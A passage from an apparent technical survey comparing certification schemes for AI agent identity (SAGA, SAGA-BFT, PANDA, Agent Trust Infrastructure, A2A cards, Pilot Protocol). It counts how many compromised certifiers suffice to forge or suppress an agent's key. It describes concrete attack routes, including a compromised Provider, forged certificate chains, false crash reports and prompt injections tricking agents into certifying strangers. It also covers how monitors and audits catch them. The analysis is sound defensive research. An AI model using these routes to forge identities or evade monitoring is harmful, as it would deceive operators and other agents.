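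Separate operators protect against dangers such as a dishonest company or a stolen administrator password, but not against weaknesses in a model they all use. Running separate models, in turn, doesn't protect against a single operator who holds all the keys.

Relays that run ordinary code avoid the model's weaknesses, since such code forwards an injected instruction without acting on it. But they can still share bugs. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs, so having independent teams write the relays' code does not guarantee that paths will fail separately.

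## 2025 and 2026: How many compromised certifiers current agent schemes survive

Recent identity schemes for AI agents differ mainly in who certifies an agent's key. Some use a central provider, some let each organisation certify its own agents, and at least one lets agents certify each other. None of the schemes described here requires a receiver to compare disjoint trust paths before accepting a key. We can still work out, for each scheme, how many certifiers an attacker would have to compromise to make A accept a forged key for B, and how many to prevent A from getting B's genuine key.

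### SAGA: a certificate authority and a Provider

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture in which people register their agents with a central service called the Provider. The Provider stores each agent's address, its public keys and its owner's rules about who may contact it. An external certificate authority certifies the owners' and agents' keys, and each owner also signs its agents' addresses and keys.

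To contact B, A asks the Provider, which checks whether B's owner allows this. If so, the Provider sends A the owner's certificate, B's address and keys with the owner's signature, and a one-time key for B. A checks the certificate and signatures, then connects to B directly. B checks A's certificates and a signature that the Provider issued when A registered. The two agents combine A's long-term key with the one-time key to compute a shared secret, which B uses to encrypt an access token for A. The token allows a limited number of requests and expires at a set time, after which A needs another one-time key from the Provider.

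A compromised Provider can't replace B's key, because it can't sign for the owner or the certificate authority. A compromised certificate authority can replace it by certifying a false key for B's owner and using that key to sign a false one for B. It can also issue a certificate in the Provider's name, so that A queries the attacker's server. The attacker must also intercept A's traffic, but needs only one compromised certifier.

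B is better protected against a false A. B requires both a certificate from the authority and a signature from the Provider, so an attacker needs to compromise both. However, owners learn the Provider's key from a certificate issued by the authority, so if the authority was already compromised when B's owner joined, it could have supplied a false key for the Provider too.

Syros and colleagues' prototype loses this separation because its certificate authority is part of the Provider. An attacker who takes over the whole Provider, including the authority's signing key, can forge any agent's key.

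In either version, one compromised party is enough for suppression, because the Provider can refuse to give A a one-time key. Agents with a valid token can continue to communicate until it runs out. A larger token allowance makes them less dependent on the Provider, but it also gives a compromised agent more time to do harm. When Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of malicious agent, SAGA rejected all but one, which had a valid token and could use it until it ran out.

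The SAGA paper also claims that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks, because every agent has a unique registered identity. But one owner may register several agents, so a group that takes votes should count owners rather than agents. It can do this because each agent's identifier contains its owner's email address, though it relies on the Provider to check that each owner is a different person.

SAGA is cheap to run. In three test tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds, it added 0.165 seconds.

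### Sixteen attacks from inside the Provider

SAGA's security analysis assumes that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may try to learn from the data it handles. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) drops this assumption. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also helped design SAGA.

They divided the Provider into a protocol manager that handles requests, an access control engine that applies the owners' rules, and a database. They carried out 16 attacks, seven from the protocol manager, two from the access control engine, and seven from the database.

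| Effect | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shut out a legitimate user | 2 | The database discards a registration and reports success |
| Admit a user nobody has checked | 1 | The protocol manager skips the identity check |
| Steal private data | 2 | The protocol manager copies a user's password |
| Block an owner's changes | 2 | The protocol manager ignores a request to revoke an agent |
| Allow forbidden contact | 4 | The protocol manager hands out all of an agent's one-time keys at once |
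| Prevent permitted contact | 5 | The database deletes an agent's one-time keys |

None of these attacks gives A a false key for B, but two of them can increase the number of compromised agents that the others have to allow for. If the Provider stops checking new users, one person can bring in many Sybil identities. If it ignores a revocation but reports success, a compromised agent stays in the network while its owner believes it was removed.

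### Replicating the Provider

The SAGA paper had suggested running the Provider on several machines with Raft, a procedure that keeps copies of a service identical. Raft needs 2f+1 copies so that a majority remains when f fail. This requirement is unrelated to the 2f+1 rule for disjoint paths. Raft assumes that a failed copy stops working and never sends false messages. Laws and colleagues instead let the attacker control up to f copies, including the leader. In a group of three, an attacker who controls only the leader can therefore deceive the users.

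Their alternative, SAGA-BFT, uses an agreement procedure that tolerates lying copies, so it needs 3f+1 of them, as in the bound from 1980.

| f | Copies needed if failed ones only stop (2f+1) | Copies needed if failed ones may lie (3f+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

One compromised copy out of four cannot falsify a record or block a request, but two could do both. In general, a scheme designed to tolerate f compromised copies loses this guarantee at f+1.

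Replicating the Provider gives an attacker more places to steal the users' private data from, because every copy holds it. The certificate authority also remains a single certifier, so an attacker who has its key can still forge B's key, however many copies of the Provider there are.

SAGA-BFT also had only about 1% of SAGA's throughput for the most common kind of request. This figure covers a replicated database but not the replicated protocol manager and access control engine that the full design also requires. Developers could use an existing product for the database, but they would have to build the other two components specially.

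The delay looks more acceptable. Laws and colleagues estimated it for two agents in Europe and Asia with a Provider in the United States. SAGA-BFT added 2.452 seconds, compared with 0.323 seconds for SAGA, while the language models' processing took between 8 and 34 seconds. These estimates assume that all copies of the database are on one local network. To protect against a dishonest employee at one data centre, an operator would have to spread the copies over several, and every round of agreement would then take longer.

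An operator can also reserve replication for the most sensitive agents. In SAGA-HYB, several Providers each manage some of the agents. With one replicated Provider among ten, the average delay was 0.632 seconds. A compromised Provider then affects only about a tenth of the agents, but it fully controls those.

### Detecting a dishonest Provider

Laws and colleagues also offer two methods with lower overhead, which detect a dishonest Provider but don't prevent its first attack. Certificate Transparency has the same limitation.

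In SAGA-MON, a separate program compares the requests that reach the Provider with the changes in its database. A request that leads to no change within a short time, or a change that nobody requested, reveals an attack. This method detected every attack in the experiment after a brief delay, and SAGA kept about 95% of its throughput. An attacker would also have to compromise the monitoring program or its records to stay hidden.

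In SAGA-AUD, owners test the Provider by sending it requests to which they know the right answer. An owner might register an agent, revoke it, and then check whether the Provider still lets anyone reach it. Throughput was about 85% of SAGA's when these tests made up a quarter of the load.

Suppose the Provider misbehaves at random on a share a of requests, and a test always fails when the Provider misbehaves on it. A round of m tests then detects the Provider with probability 1 − (1 − a)^m. With four tests every 15 seconds and a = 30%, this probability is 76% per round, and detection takes 20 seconds on average. If the Provider misbehaves on only one request in a thousand, detection takes more than an hour on average.

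This calculation treats the tests as a fair sample of the Provider's behaviour. Laws and colleagues therefore advise auditors to imitate ordinary users, so that the Provider can't recognise them. But a Provider that only wants to cut off B doesn't need to recognise auditors, because it can answer every request about other agents correctly. Only B's owner and the agents that try to reach B will see wrong answers. An owner therefore has to test access to its own working agents, not just to agents created for the test.

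### PANDA: agents that certify each other

In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) have agents certify each other's keys, as PGP users did, instead of relying on a central authority. They argue that a central authority becomes a bottleneck as the network grows, and that independent organisations may have no party they all trust.

A newcomer first proves its identity to an existing member outside the network, for example through a real-world connection between their operators. The member then signs and issues a certificate containing the newcomer's public key, its identity, a list of what it can do, and the time of issue. Agents pass certificates to one another and store the ones they receive.

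Every agent chooses an anchor, which is either itself or one of the network's founding agents, and a maximum depth n. It then builds its set of trusted agents step by step:

T₀ = {anchor}

Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ and every agent that has a valid certificate from a member of Tₖ₋₁

A trusts everyone in Tₙ, so a single chain of at most n certificates from the anchor is enough (an acceptance threshold of q = 1).

Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested how far this trust spreads. Over one minute, 1,000 agents joined a network with five founding agents, which had certified one another. Each newcomer obtained certificates from two randomly chosen members. For another 30 seconds, about one agent joined and one left every second. At a depth of three, agents trusted nearly 70% of the network when they used a founding agent as the anchor, but only about 100 other agents when they used themselves.

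The paper also reports a "trusted precision" above 99%, which is the share of trusted agents that were still running, not the share that were honest. No certifier in the experiment was malicious, so the result provides no evidence about forgery. In other experiments, Laws and Nita-Rotaru made agents crash or return irrelevant search results, but none of these agents issued a false certificate.

### What one compromised member could do in PANDA

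A single chain is enough, so one compromised member can forge B's key. Suppose A uses the founding agent G as its anchor, with a depth of three, and G has certified P. If P is compromised, it can generate a key and certify it as B's. A accepts this key because the chain G–P–B is valid. If B's genuine certificate has also reached A, A holds two keys for B, and the trust definition has no rule for choosing between them.

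P can also invent agents and certify them, and A trusts every invented agent within three certificates of G.

Newcomers in the experiment needed two certificates to join, but this doesn't stop P, because the trust definition requires only one. The depth limit gives some protection because an agent at the maximum depth can't bring in anyone else. Without a limit, any of the 1,000 members could forge B's key. If each member independently had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 63%.

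A PANDA certificate both confirms a newcomer's key and makes the newcomer a certifier, two steps that Levien and Aiken kept separate. If an injected instruction tricks an honest agent into certifying a stranger, the stranger can immediately certify others.

### Requiring disjoint chains in PANDA

If A instead followed the f+1 rule with f = 1, P could provide only one of the two disjoint chains that a false key would need.

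The network in the experiment has enough certificates for this. Each newcomer has two certifiers that joined before it, so if any one member is removed, at least one certifier remains. That certifier is either a founder or has a remaining certifier of its own, and so on back to a founder. By Menger's theorem, every newcomer therefore has two chains that begin at different founders and share no agent except the newcomer. To use both chains, A has to know both founders' keys from the beginning, but PANDA gives it only one anchor. Every chain then starts from that anchor, which can forge any key if it is compromised. A may also have to allow longer chains, because one of the two may exceed its depth limit.

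If a compromised certifier may also withhold its certificate, the 2f+1 rule requires three disjoint chains for f = 1. About a third of the agents in the experiment could not have had three when the joining stage ended, because an agent begins with two certifiers and gains another only when a later newcomer chooses it and they exchange certificates. If a share x of the network has joined by the time an agent arrives, the chance that no later newcomer chooses it is roughly x², which averages to one third over all agents.

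Laws and Nita-Rotaru also tried three certificates per newcomer. This increased the number of trusted agents only slightly, so they suggest two as a reasonable default, the number the Debian software project uses for its developers. But they measured only how many agents trusted each other. A third certificate would help much more against a compromised certifier, because A could then require two chains out of three.

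In PANDA's present form, both of B's certifiers must usually withhold their certificates to suppress B, since either one can provide the single chain that A needs. But a single compromised agent could perhaps suppress B by repeatedly reporting it as crashed. When an agent concludes that another has crashed, it tells the whole network to remove that agent from its records. An agent that learns of its own removal can cancel it by announcing itself again. The paper describes this as a remedy for honest mistakes and gives no defence against deliberate false reports.

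### Agent Trust Infrastructure: one authority per organisation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) gives each organisation its own certificate authority, with no root authority above these. The organisations exchange their authorities' public keys in advance. An agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, and its certificate links this identifier to an organisation and a role.

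A receiver accepts an authority's certificates only for agents in that authority's own organisation, which limits the damage from a break-in. DigiNotar could issue a certificate for google.com, but a compromised authority in ATI can't certify a key for another organisation's agent. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, an attack that tried this failed every time with the rule in place. Without protection, it failed 75% of the time because some language models refused the request.

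Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that one compromised authority can still forge the key of any agent in its own organisation. It can also create as many agents there as it likes. If agents from several organisations vote, each organisation should therefore have one vote. The test federation had eight organisations, so under the 3f+1 bound it could reach agreement with up to two of them compromised.

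Messages are easier to suppress than the number of organisations suggests. In the test federation, only one agent in each organisation, the liaison, could contact other organisations. All messages between two organisations therefore passed through the same two liaisons, and either could have dropped them. Nguyen and Husain treat availability under load and the encryption of traffic between organisations as out of scope.

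The experiment also couldn't show what happens when a liaison forges messages. It ran all eight organisations in one process and checked the sender's signature and certificate only once, when a request entered the federation. When one liaison passed the request to another, ATI checked only that the receiving organisation hadn't revoked its partner. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would send the signature and certificate with the request at every hop.

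ATI also tries to detect some compromised agents. An agent's identity token can list its approved model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator. The agent's host reports what the agent is currently running, and the receiver compares that report with the token. In the simulation, similar checks stopped every attempt to swap the model, replace a tool or edit the system prompt. But a compromised host can send a false report. An agent that follows an injected instruction also passes, because its model, tools and system prompt are unchanged. With ATI, 52% of prompt injections failed, compared with 51% without it.

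Over all 14 kinds of attack, the share that failed rose from 43% to 84%. These totals call for some caution because the agents ran on small, fairly old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and Nguyen and Husain worked out some figures by reasoning about the checks instead of running them. Four of the five models that judged the results were also tested. The certificate results should carry over to other models better than the rest, because ordinary code makes the decision. All the checks for a typical request took about 174 microseconds.

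### Agent cards and decentralised identifiers

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in 2025, lets agents from different developers find and contact each other. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, called an agent card, at a standard web address. According to Syros and colleagues, agents then communicate directly and rely on ordinary web authentication, without a central registry.

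If A fetches B's card from B's website, the card is only as reliable as the website's certificate. As with browsers, one compromised certificate authority is probably enough to forge the card if the attacker can also redirect A's traffic.

A digital signature on the card helps only if A rejects unsigned cards, because otherwise the attacker can leave the signature out. A must also get the signing key from somewhere other than the website that hosts the card, since an attacker who can replace the card there can also replace the key. If A's operator installed the key by hand, or a separate authority certified it, the attacker has to defeat that protection as well.

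An authority can't easily suppress B's card by refusing a certificate, because B can go to another authority. But if only one web server holds the card, whoever controls that server can remove it.

Other projects, such as the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, spread the directory itself over many machines. Laws and colleagues point out that the AGNTCY design doesn't consider that some of these machines may be compromised. Such a directory can survive crashes but still return false entries.

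Decentralised identifiers address a different problem, the one Borcherding studied, in which a compromised agent gives different keys to different agents. Laws and Nita-Rotaru mention a design by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues that records agents' identities on a decentralised ledger. If the ledger works correctly, the agent can't do this, because everyone who looks up its identifier finds the same entry.

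The ledger alone doesn't show who is behind an identifier, so the design relies on credentials from third parties that the agents trust in common. If A accepts a credential from any one issuer, a compromised issuer can attach B's name to the attacker's identifier. A could instead require matching credentials from f+1 independent issuers, but B would then need credentials from 2f+1 issuers, as with trust paths.

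### How many disjoint paths a real agent network offers

An agent can demand several trust paths only if the network contains them. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) reports measurements of an existing network of 626 agents that used the Pilot Protocol, which lets two agents communicate only after both have agreed to a trust link. Calin also wrote the paper that introduced the protocol, so the study is not independent.

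Two agents joined by a Pilot trust link don't vouch for each other to anyone else, so the link isn't a certificate. The links can still show how many trust paths there could be if every linked pair certified each other.

On 11 February 2026, the network had 1,567 links between different agents, or about five per agent. Sixty-six agents had no links to others, 44 were in isolated pairs, and 12 were in isolated groups of three. Under the 2f+1 rule, tolerating one compromised certifier requires three disjoint paths between two agents. Only one of those paths can be a direct link, and each of the others needs a different agent in between, so the two agents must belong to a group of at least four. These 122 agents therefore can't tolerate even one compromised certifier, which leaves at most 504 agents, or 80.5%, that could.

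The true share is probably much lower, because an agent also needs at least three links to other agents. The most common number of links per agent was three, but this count includes self-links, and 401 agents had links to themselves. The reported average of 6.29 links matches the totals only if each self-link counts twice, so some agents with a count of three may have had just one link to another agent.

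Even two well-connected agents may have no path between them. The largest connected group contained 412 agents and the next largest 36. Two agents chosen at random had about a 44% chance of having any path between them.

The links may also be less independent than they look. Agents often had links to others with neighbouring addresses, which the network assigns in order of registration. Calin suggests that agents tend to trust those that joined at about the same time. Alternatively, one operator may have registered several agents in a row and linked them to each other. Disjoint paths through these agents would then all depend on that operator. Calin states that most of the agents joined without human direction, but also mentions automated setup scripts as a possible cause of the self-links. Such scripts could have created other links too.

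The Pilot Protocol has a central registry, which assigns addresses, looks up names and relays the first contact between two agents. A compromised registry can prevent new links. It may also be able to pass off its own keys as B's, unless A can check B's key in some other way.

### The schemes compared

The table gives the numbers for the case where A wants to contact B and needs B's key. The entries for the modified PANDA assume that B has three disjoint chains and that A knows the keys of three founding agents.

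| Scheme | Who certifies B's key | Trust paths A demands | Compromised certifiers needed to forge B's key | Compromised parties needed to suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | An external certificate authority | 1 | 1 | 1 (the authority or the Provider) |
| SAGA prototype | An authority inside the Provider | 1 | 1 | 1 (the Provider) |
| SAGA-BFT | An external certificate authority | 1 | 1 | 1 (the authority), or f+1 of the Provider's 3f+1 copies |
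| PANDA | Any trusted member | 1 | 1 | Usually 2, perhaps 1 with false crash reports |
| PANDA, modified to require two disjoint chains | Any trusted member | 2 | 2 | 2, perhaps 1 with false crash reports |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | The authority of B's organisation | 1 | 1 (only for agents of its own organisation) | 1 (the authority or a liaison) |
| Agent2Agent card on B's website | Any web authority that A accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 (the server that holds the card) |
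| Decentralised identifier with credentials | Any issuer that A accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 if B has only one issuer |
| Pilot Protocol | Nobody; the registry relays first contact | None | Perhaps 1 (the registry) | 1 (the registry) |
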